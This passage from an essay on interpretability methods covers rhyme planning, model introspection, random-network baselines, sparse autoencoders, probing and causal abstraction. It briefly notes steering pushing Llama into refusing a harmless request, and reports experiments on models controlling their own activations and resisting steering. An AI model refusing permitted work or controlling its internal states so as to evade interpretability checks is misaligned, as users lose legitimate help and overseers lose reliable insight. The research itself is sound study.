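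"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" uses a trained substitute for the model's MLPs, made up of 30 million features that are mostly inactive and often easy to interpret. It traces which features contributed to the word "rabbit" at the end of a rhyming couplet. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for wording that usually precedes a comparison, such as "like a".

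The researchers tested this account by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the middle of the line to lead up to it. When they added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. In the carrot example, the intervention worked only at the line break.

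This result is good evidence of a goal, because changing one state changes both the last word and the words leading to it. It is also some evidence of choice, since the model uses different words to reach different endings. The evidence for a link is weaker, because the connection from "rabbit" to "like a" may be fixed in the weights, in which case no separate state represents that a comparison would help. To test adjustment, researchers could force the line to begin with words that make "rabbit" awkward and see whether the model finds another way to reach it.

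The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successful cases.

Later work on open models has produced mixed results. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a word as planned only if the model's internal representation of it both causes the word to appear later and influences the words before it. The paper tests Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the smallest two models always chose "a". Removing the features for the planned word made a correct "an" less likely, and strengthening them in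 failed cases made it much more likely.

The same models planned very little in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new line led up to that rhyme no better than the original line did. The models seemed to have a goal without choosing words that would help them reach it.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more favourable to planning in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, adding a vector at the end of the first line to change the rhyme, such as from "-ing" to "-ight". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in that word. The models completed the altered lines with the new rhyme about as often as they completed ordinary lines with the original one. Maar and colleagues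 conclude that implicit planning is universal.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they compared the two lines, which may have hidden a difference between them. Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme in every model by intervening on the last word of the first line. But that intervention may just make the model treat the line as ending in a different sound, which is more like changing the prompt than a plan. Intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

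In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared two positions in rhyming couplets, the last word of the first line and the line break after it, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. They replaced the model's internal state at one position with the state from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In the largest model of each family, a probe (a small model trained to read information from activations) could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. But replacing that state changed the rhyme only in Gemma 3 27B, in up to 63% of completions. That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

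Some models appear to form a goal before they start a line, though many may look back at the rhyming word only when they need it. In either case, the means of reaching the rhyme are the words the model writes. A model that plans to end on "rabbit" uses attention heads much as a climber uses muscle fibres, and none of these experiments found a state that represents a head or neuron as a means to its goal.

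### Controlling internal states on request

Experiments in which researchers ask models to change their own activations are more relevant to the claim about neurons. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the activations matched a vector for that word as the model wrote.

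In every model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word. Promising a reward for thinking about it had a very similar effect. Mentioning it, as in "I often think about aquariums", made much less difference or none. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation faded to its baseline level by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

These results appear under the heading "Intentional Control of Internal States". They are mainly relevant to the goal condition, because an instruction about an internal state changes that state. They don't show that the model chose among ways of changing the state or represented how any of them worked. Lindsey notes that the mechanism is probably similar to the one the model would use to talk about the word.

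Feedback provides a stricter test, because a model pursuing a goal should adjust when it scores badly. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences with labels calculated from the models' own activations, then asked them to produce a chosen label. Aoki and colleagues (2026) objected that a model could learn from the examples which sentences get which label, without any access to its activations. When they had models repeat a fixed sentence instead, they found no reliable control.

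In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026), Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They asked models to raise or lower a score computed from their own activations and showed them the new score after every turn. Gemma-4-31B shifted its score by 24 points on a 100-point scale when it wrote its own sentences. But other models of similar competence could shift Gemma's score by as much when they wrote the sentences instead, so Gemma didn't need special access to its own activations to achieve this result.

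In the next experiment, the sentence was fixed, so a model could change its score only by processing the same words differently. Seven of the ten models showed no control. In the other three, after the researchers subtracted the effect of random feedback, the scores under instructions to raise them and to lower them ended up at most 2 points apart. This is evidence of a very small adjustment inside a network. The models had 9 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better.

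Another of Lindsey's experiments relates to Anscombe's view that people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves. Lindsey forced Claude to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. When Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to its activations before the forced answer, Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim the word as intentional. Adding the vector afterwards did not have this effect.

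Opus 4.1's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal states, not only on rereading the text. But those states may have been predictions of the next word rather than intentions to say it. A language model produces text by predicting it, so the two are hard to distinguish with this experiment.

### Detecting and correcting a disturbance

The imagined network has to detect that a component is missing. The closest experiments on real models add a concept vector to the activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, also reports moderate detection with no false positives. Detection was strongest when the model answered as a trained assistant. *Latent Introspection* (2026)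 found that the logits of the open models it tested reflected the injection, even though the models' written answers denied it by default.

Critics dispute what this detection shows. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own state as altered or only react to something irregular and then report it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models could detect that something was wrong but often guessed the wrong concept. A network that only detected an irregularity might register a loss, but it would lack information about which component was missing or which substitute to use.

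A model also corrected its course in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, by McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026). They asked models to explain something, such as how to calculate probabilities, while steering the models' activations towards an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes began to write about body positions, broke off with a phrase such as "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. It restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, compared with under 1% for four smaller models. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

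This looks like adjustment towards the goal of answering the question. Telling the model to get back on track if it went off topic raised the share of responses with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. But reading the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect anything unusual in its activations. When the researchers gave an undisturbed copy the same text as the start of its own answer, it restarted more often than the disturbed model did.

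It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards, since the disturbance continues. Responses scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance with no earlier on-topic text, 30.4 after ordinary on-topic text and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement seen after a correction. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may help more than ordinary text does, or that self-correction may engage other mechanisms in the model.

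*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for disturbed activations to recover without a goal. It compares a language model to a dead trout, which can move upstream in turbulent water because of how its body bends. The hypothesis is that a model's layers similarly funnel disturbed activations towards "basins", regions that produce coherent text. In the experiments, artificial activations tended to shrink in layers where natural ones grow, then behaved more like natural ones after further layers. This is indirect evidence that the artificial activations moved towards a natural region.

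Passive recovery of this kind should make the output coherent, but it needn't restore the right answer. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found one basin for refusing a request and another for complying with it. Pushing the activation into the refusal basin at a single token was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request, and the later layers did not correct the error.

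## Statistical pattern: telling learned organisation from what any network would show

People who doubt that a network does something on purpose often say that it shows a "mere statistical pattern". This objection has to be about what the pattern does in the network, or whether the network contains it at all, because gradient descent builds everything in a trained network out of statistical regularities in text. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which suppresses repeated words, is as much a product of statistics as two neurons whose activations happen to rise and fall together.

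Suppose a researcher finds two neurons that are both active whenever a sentence calls for a name, and suggests that they are redundant. This pattern could belong to any of at least four grades.

| Grade | What it would mean for the two neurons |
|---|---|
| Artefact of the method | The same search would have found a similar pair in a network that had learned nothing relevant |
| Present but unused | Both neurons carry the name, but no later component depends on the overlap |
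| Used on a narrow range of inputs | One neuron can replace the other, but only in sentences like the Mary-and-John one |
| Used on many kinds of input | One neuron can replace the other across ordinary text |

Researchers need interventions to decide whether a network uses a pattern, and on which inputs. They can usually rule out an artefact more easily, by comparing their result with a null baseline, which is what the same method gives where the claimed structure can't be present.

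### What each baseline rules out

A researcher can repeat the whole analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. If the result is just as strong, training can't explain it.

A network with random weights still has some structure. Each word always enters as the same vector, and the fixed random matrices transform that vector the same way each time, so information about the word survives. The network also normalises its residual stream, so removing a head from an untrained GPT-2 could produce what looks like slight self-repair. A pattern that is just as strong in a random network may therefore be real, but training didn't produce it.

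**Shuffled labels.** This baseline is mainly for probes. Suppose a researcher has trained a probe to tell nouns from verbs using a network's activations. They then shuffle the labels at random among the examples, train a new probe and test it on examples it hasn't seen. No rule now connects the activations to the labels, so the score should fall to chance. A score that stays above chance probably means there is a mistake in the evaluation, such as testing on the training examples. If the score does fall, the original result is unlikely to be a fluke of the sample, but we still don't know how much of it came from the probe's own learning rather than the network's organisation.

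John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to measure how much the probe itself contributes to its score. They gave each word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be A and "run" always B. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, but a flexible probe can memorise them and then score well on new sentences that contain the same words. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between a probe's score on the real task and its score on the control task selectivity. They found that popular probes on ELMo, an earlier language model, were not selective.

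For example, suppose that two probes each choose between two equally common labels, so guessing would give 50%.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Simple | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The flexible probe is more accurate, but it can score 85% by memorising random labels, so it may have reached 90% in much the same way. The simple probe can't memorise random labels, so its 80% is better evidence that the activations hold the information in an easily readable form. The flexible probe may have had the same information available, since both could have used the same activations.

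A gap of 5 points might also be luck. With 100 test words, the gap would be about the size of its standard error, while with 1,000 it would be more than three times its standard error. Using more test words would let us estimate the gap more precisely, but wouldn't make it bigger.

The simple probe could still fail a comparison with an untrained network. If it scored 78% on the same network before training, training added only 2 points. Control tasks test whether the score comes from the probe itself, so an untrained network is still needed to measure what training contributed.

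**Matched random directions or components.** If removing a neuron lowers the right answer's logit, removing any neuron with an equally large output might do the same. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment on random neurons from the same layer with outputs of similar size, or on random directions of the same length. If the chosen neuron has a larger effect, the result depends on that neuron and not just on the amount of disturbance. Gong and colleagues used this kind of control when they tested the wrong heads, matched to the name movers in depth and effect.

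### Dead salmon

Testing many components also requires a correction for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 50 of 1,000 unrelated neurons will pass by chance. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues illustrated the problem by putting a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showing it photographs of people in social situations. Without the correction, standard analysis found "active" regions. *Go Figure* (2025) notes that many readers misunderstood the study's message because its only figure showed the uncorrected results.

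*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem but that correcting for multiple tests solves only the easy cases. In the harder ones, an effect is large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised network. The paper proposes a test that works for any method that produces a score:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
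2. Apply it to $B$ randomised versions of the network and record their scores.
3. Count how many of the randomised versions score at least $T_{\text{obs}}$, and call this number $k$.
4. Calculate $p = (1+k)/(B+1)$.

If 3 of 100 randomised networks do as well as the trained one, $p$ is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible value is about 0.01 with 100 networks and just below 0.05 with 20.

The paper tested this on BERT, using probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the trained network's score was not statistically distinguishable from the scores of 100 randomised networks at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers could be distinguished from the randomised networks. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, because much of it is available from the words themselves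 and survives random processing.

A third experiment measured how well probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. This time the randomised networks kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that tokens start with. Those vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the last layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations, which is very unlikely to be luck. Even so, most of what the probes read was already in the embeddings, so reporting only the final score would greatly overstate what the layers contributed.

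### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Sparse autoencoders are a popular way to look for meaningful units inside a network, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. An autoencoder describes each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i .$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, $z_i$ is how much of it is present, and $b$ is a constant vector. Most of the $z_i$ are zero. Training adjusts the directions, and the encoder that calculates the amounts, to bring the sum as close to $h$ as possible. In a typical set-up for GPT-2, the sum uses 64 of 16,384 directions to approximate a vector of 768 numbers. Researchers call each direction and its amount a feature.

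The list of features is too long to inspect by hand, so a language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements". A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. If it predicts well, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the random copies' automated interpretability scores were about as high as the trained models'. The gap was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding that these scores distinguish trained from random single-layer networks.

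The researchers also ran a trained model in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. Its features scored close to chance, which helps to explain the other results. In an ordinary random network, the word "papers" always produces similar activations. An autoencoder can form a feature for that word, and "the word papers" then describes the feature accurately. Heap and colleagues found such a feature in the 6.9-billion-parameter model before training. A high score shows that a feature responds consistently to something, and this can happen even if the network has learned nothing.

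Another measure did distinguish the trained models from the random copies. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they were more abstract, whereas features in the random copies stayed tied to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that the average score can't show whether autoencoders find anything extra in trained models.

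In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the network trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They froze the directions at random values in one version and the encoder in another. In a third version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The third version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. Its average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders, and it explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%.

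The conclusion that random baselines match trained autoencoders is too strong if it rests on the version that only partly froze the directions. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but under the 0.8 rule, a direction that started at right angles to a real feature could turn until its similarity to that feature was 0.6. This left plenty of room to learn. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 58%. On a test of whether editing features changes one fact without disturbing others, the score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

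The probing results are more damaging. For each concept, such as the topic of a news story, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single feature that best separated examples with the concept from examples without it. An ordinary autoencoder reached an accuracy of 0.70, and one with a random encoder reached 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50, so the random encoder achieved three-quarters of the ordinary autoencoder's improvement over guessing. They suggest that among more than 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who searches thousands of neurons for one that represents names could also find a match by chance.

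Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a measure that separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting values, and counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if it had a match there with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and roughly a tenth in at most 5%. When they repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the large group of stable features collapsed, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly.

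They also tested whether stable features affected the model's predictions more than unstable ones. Unstable features are active less often, so removing equal numbers of each would have been an unfair comparison. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, and removing the stable ones still had a much larger effect.

A feature that doesn't reappear may still be real. Several real features may lie in the same plane, and many pairs of axes describe a plane equally well, so each autoencoder may learn a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. Features that shared a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the autoencoders recovered much of the plane. The unstable features of GPT-2 also spanned similar regions from one run to the next.

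### Neurons that recur across training runs

All 96 of those autoencoders described one network. A stricter test is whether separately trained networks contain the same neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) applied this test to five versions of GPT-2 with different random seeds, which set the initial weights. They ran the models on 100 million tokens and compared every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four.

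For each neuron, they recorded the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. The best match among tens of thousands of candidates will look fairly good even if nothing special connects the two neurons, so the researchers needed a baseline. They replaced each layer's neurons with random mixtures of those neurons and searched again. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i = \text{average over models}\left(\text{best match among neurons} - \text{best match among mixtures}\right).$$

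A neuron whose best matches average 0.8 among neurons and 0.2 among mixtures has an excess of 0.6. The mixtures contain much the same information as the neurons, so a high excess means that the individual neuron recurs, not just the information in its layer.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues found this difference surprising. They acknowledge that no principled threshold exists, so the exact percentages depend on their choice of 0.5. The recurring neurons usually had clear roles. Some responded to words beginning with a particular letter, and one was active when the previous token contained a comma.

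A chance match between two networks would not normally repeat in all the others, so recurrence suggests a shared cause. These networks had the same architecture and training data, and either could be that cause. A pattern can also recur without having a purpose, as snowflakes have six sides wherever they form because of how water molecules bond. Likewise, the repair that comes from normalisation should recur in every network that normalises its output, whatever training selected.

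A useful structure may also fail to recur in the same neurons, since two networks can divide the same computation differently. For redundancy, asking whether the arrangement recurs would be more informative than asking whether the same neurons do. A researcher could look for name movers and their backups in all five versions of GPT-2 small, then compare how much the effect of removing them together exceeds the sum of the effects of removing them separately. If the excess appeared in every version, it would probably not be an accident of one training run, though it could still be a by-product in all of them.

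### How similar two neurons would be anyway

Suppose the researcher who found the two name-related neurons reports a correlation of 0.55 between their activations as evidence that they are redundant. The strength of this evidence depends on how the researcher found the neurons and what they have in common.

For two unrelated neurons measured on $n$ independent tokens, the correlation typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.1 for 100 tokens. But GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, which make about 680 million pairs. If the activations were roughly bell-shaped, the highest correlation among that many unrelated pairs would be about 0.55 on 100 tokens by chance. It would fall to about 0.19 on 1,000 tokens and be negligible on 100 million.

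Chance correlations are a bigger problem with real neurons, because many are inactive most of the time. If two neurons are each active on only one token in a sample of 100, and it happens to be the same token, their correlation is 1. The researcher should therefore choose the pair on one set of texts and measure its correlation again on another.

More data won't remove the effect of a shared input. Let $s$ be a signal that both neurons read, and let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the unrelated parts of their activations:

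$$n_1 = s + e_1, \qquad n_2 = s + e_2 .$$

If $e_1$ and $e_2$ have the same variance, the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(e)} .$$

If a shared signal accounts for 55% of the variation in each of two neurons, their correlation is 0.55. That signal could be as ordinary as whether the current word has a capital letter. Neurons in the same layer read the same residual stream, and if the stream varies much more in a few directions than in others, even neurons with random weights will be correlated.

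To find out how much of the correlation this explains, the researcher could give both neurons random input weights of the same length, run the same texts and repeat this many times. If the original pair was chosen as the most correlated of many, each repeat should also select the most correlated pair from the same number of candidates. A correlation well above those found with random weights would suggest that training gave the two neurons similar inputs. The researcher could also compare the neurons only on capitalised words, or only on names, to see whether any correlation remains.

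However, components can be redundant even when a shared input explains their correlation, and ruling out a shared input doesn't establish redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which components A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A and B have a correlation of 1 entirely because of their shared input, and they are redundant because either is enough to produce the output. If the output depended only on A, the correlation would still be 1, but B could not replace A.

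A fully dormant backup hardly varies while the main component works, so its activations may show almost no correlation with the main component's.

In this example, a researcher looking for the smallest set of components that reproduces the output will find two equally good answers, A alone and B alone. Neither reveals the redundancy, so the researcher has to set the components directly. When X is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the output 1, which an explanation that includes only B can't predict. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only A, which leaves the one that includes both.

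The interaction measure from the joint removals also needs a baseline, because normalisation makes the effects of two removals slightly non-additive for almost any pair. A small positive interaction is therefore weak evidence by itself. The researcher should compare it with the interactions of random pairs from the same layers with similar individual effects. If the two name-related neurons interact clearly more strongly than those pairs on new text, the result is unlikely to be an artefact of the search or of normalisation.

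## Use: causal evidence that the network relies on a structure

A pattern that passes every comparison with a random network may still have no effect on the trained network's output. Suppose a probe can detect the name "Mary" from a neuron's activations almost perfectly. Later layers might not use this neuron, or might use it only to predict that the next word is a name. The probe's accuracy shows only that the information is available. To show that the network uses this information, a researcher has to change it and check whether the output changes as predicted.

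### Conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property of the text. The part must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible in principle for the part to get the property wrong. We can apply these conditions to a neuron that is active on French text.

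Harding tests for information with a probe. If half of the texts are French, someone who hasn't seen the neuron's activation has one bit of uncertainty about the language. If a probe that reads the neuron has an average loss of 0.2 bits on new texts, the neuron carries at least 0.8 bits of information about the language. In general,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h) \ \ge\ H(Z) - \text{loss},$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z\mid h)$ is what remains once we know the activation.

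To test for use, a researcher changes the neuron so that it no longer indicates the language, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. The change has to remove the information in every form that later layers could plausibly read, so Harding suggests training several probes and checking them all. Probes for other properties should give the same readings as before, which is hard to achieve with a single neuron. If the neuron is also more active on informal text, its activation is still a single number, so changing it disturbs both kinds of information.

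The neuron might also be active on an English review of a restaurant called Le Petit Jardin, and the model might then predict a French word. If lowering the activation to its usual value for English improves the prediction, the neuron was misrepresenting the text as French.

Philosophers disagree about this last condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use but leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything alone. Some older definitions of information rule out error. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is true only if the probability of its being true, given the state, is 1.

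The condition has a practical advantage, whatever its philosophical merits. Many kinds of damage make a model worse, so a worse prediction is weak evidence about what a neuron represents. A corrected prediction is stronger evidence because few arbitrary changes make a wrong prediction right.

Harding treats the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition, and allows that a component may represent a property to a degree. Most of the dispute in interpretability is about use, and researchers have several tests for it.

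### Removing components

Ablation is the weakest of the main tests. It can show that the output depends on something in a component, but not what. Removing the "Mary" neuron might reduce performance because it removes information about that particular name, or because it removes the information that a name comes next. A small effect is also hard to interpret, since self-repair can hide a component's contribution.

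Researchers learn more if they remove a set of components and then, separately, remove everything except that set. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did this for subject-verb agreement in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Given "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the difference between the two logits. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ (a chosen set of components) is

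$$\frac{m(\text{only } C \text{ intact}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}.$$

Completeness is the same fraction with $C$ ablated and everything else intact. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 for completeness.

Suppose the difference is 4 logits in the full model and 0 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives 0.2, the circuit's completeness score is 0.05, and the circuit accounts for nearly all of the behaviour. But if the model without the circuit gives 3.6, it can produce the verb another way, so the circuit is sufficient but not necessary.

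Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each position in the text) that came close to perfect on both measures. They selected the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. This is good evidence that the model relies on a small set of neurons for agreement in simple sentences. The scores don't show what each neuron contributes or whether the same set works in ordinary prose.

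### Replacing an activation with its value on another input

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, is resample ablation with a replacement chosen to test a specific prediction. If later layers use a head's output to identify the city in "The Colosseum is in", replacing that output with the head's output on "The Louvre is in" should move the answer towards "Paris". If the answer only becomes less certain, that suggests the patch did some other kind of damage.

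As with other ablations, the network can end up with a combination of activations that no text would produce. A patch can also change the output through a path that the network doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem.

Their simplest kind of example needs only three hidden units. When the input is $x$, the units have activations $x$, 0 and $x$. The output is twice the middle unit plus the last unit, so it always equals $x$. Only the last unit carries information to the output, because the first isn't connected to the output and the middle one is always 0.

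| | First unit | Middle unit | Last unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Input 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Input 2, patched | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

In the last row, a researcher has patched the direction in which the first two units increase together. Their sum is 2 for the base input and 6 for the other input, so the patch adds 2 to each unit. The output changes to 6 because the patch takes information from a unit that nothing downstream uses and puts it into a unit that is normally inactive. The output would be the same if the network did represent the input along the patched direction. Patching either unit separately would have had no effect.

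Dormant backups invite the same mistake. A patch that happens to activate one could make it look like part of the normal mechanism.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the cases seen in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. (Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.) Whichever side is right about the term, patching the parts of a direction separately is a quick check.

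### Matching a whole algorithm to the network

Researchers can use causal abstraction to test all the steps of a multi-step explanation together. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to explain what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation. The system and the algorithm must match in what normally happens and in what would happen if someone changed an intermediate step.

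The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Write the proposed algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for calculating each one from earlier ones.
2. Choose the neurons that correspond to each variable, and say how their activations give its value.
3. Pick a base input and a source input. In the algorithm, set one variable to the value it has for the source input and work out the answer for the base input.
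4. In the network, copy the corresponding activations from the source run into the base run and record the output.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs. The proportion of cases in which the two answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A simplified version of an example from Geiger and colleagues illustrates these steps. A network receives two pairs of inputs, each input being 0 or 1. It should answer "yes" if the inputs match within both pairs or within neither. The proposed algorithm compares the inputs in the first pair, compares those in the second, then checks whether the two comparisons gave the same result.

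The network's first layer has four neurons:

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\text{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\text{ReLU}(x_4-x_3),$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ match, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 0. If they differ, one of the two neurons is 1. The later layers calculate

$$y=\text{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)+\text{ReLU}(h_3+h_4-h_1-h_2),$$

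and $y=0$ means "yes". We let the first two neurons stand for the first comparison and the other two for the second.

| Base input | Source input | Comparison copied | First layer after copying | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,1 and 0,0 | 1,0 and 0,0 | First | 1, 0, 0, 0 | No | No |
| 0,1 and 0,0 | 0,0 and 1,0 | Second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes | Yes |

In both rows, the copied comparison reverses the answer for the base input, as the algorithm predicts. The results for all other pairs of inputs also match the algorithm's predictions.

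Correct answers alone couldn't have established which algorithm the network uses. A different algorithm could compare the first input with the third and the second with the fourth, then check whether those comparisons agree. It would also be right for all 16 input combinations, because both algorithms are equivalent to checking whether the number of 1s is even. But this network doesn't use that algorithm, because 0,0,0,0 and 1,1,0,0 produce identical activations in the first layer, even though the first and third inputs match in 0,0,0,0 and differ in 1,1,0,0. Neither the first layer nor any later one could therefore record whether those two inputs match.

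The choice of neurons matters too. Suppose a researcher thinks that $h_1$ alone records the first comparison, and copies its value from a run on 1,0,0,1 into a run on 0,1,0,1. Neither pair matches in either input, so the answer should stay "yes", but the network answers "no". The copied $h_1$ and the original $h_2$ are now both 1, which no input could produce because $x_1$ would have to be both greater than $x_2$ and less than it.

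### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may pass these tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and more than one consistent interpretation of a single circuit. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, two different algorithms each reached 100% interchange accuracy in several locations. They call this a failure of identifiability, a term from statistics for whether the evidence can single out one answer.

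Some of this variety may be real redundancy, in which case it would be a mistake to call any one of the sufficient circuits "the" circuit. But redundancy doesn't explain why two algorithms with incompatible intermediate steps can both be mapped onto overlapping neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that predicts and controls behaviour well, or could require explanations to pass several kinds of test.

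Geiger and colleagues show how much the choice of variables matters with an example of another system for the two-pairs task. The system stores whether the first pair matches and separately works out the final answer from all four inputs. The stored comparison is useless, since changing it has no effect on the answer.

We can still describe this system as one that compares both pairs and then combines the results. Together, the stored comparison and the stored answer determine whether the second pair matches, so we can treat the second comparison as a variable. Changing the first comparison while keeping the second fixed then means changing both the stored comparison and the stored answer, which changes the output. The first comparison has a causal role under this description, although it had none under the original one. A claim about use therefore has to specify which changes count as changing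 a single variable.

### Mappings that do the work themselves

The problem gets worse when the mapping from activations to variables can be arbitrarily complex. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, such a mapping exists between any algorithm and any network that solves the same task.

The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, and that each possible output can be produced by some activation in each layer. A flexible enough mapping can then identify the input from its activation, determine what the algorithm would output after a change, and supply an activation that makes the network produce that output, so the mapping does the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

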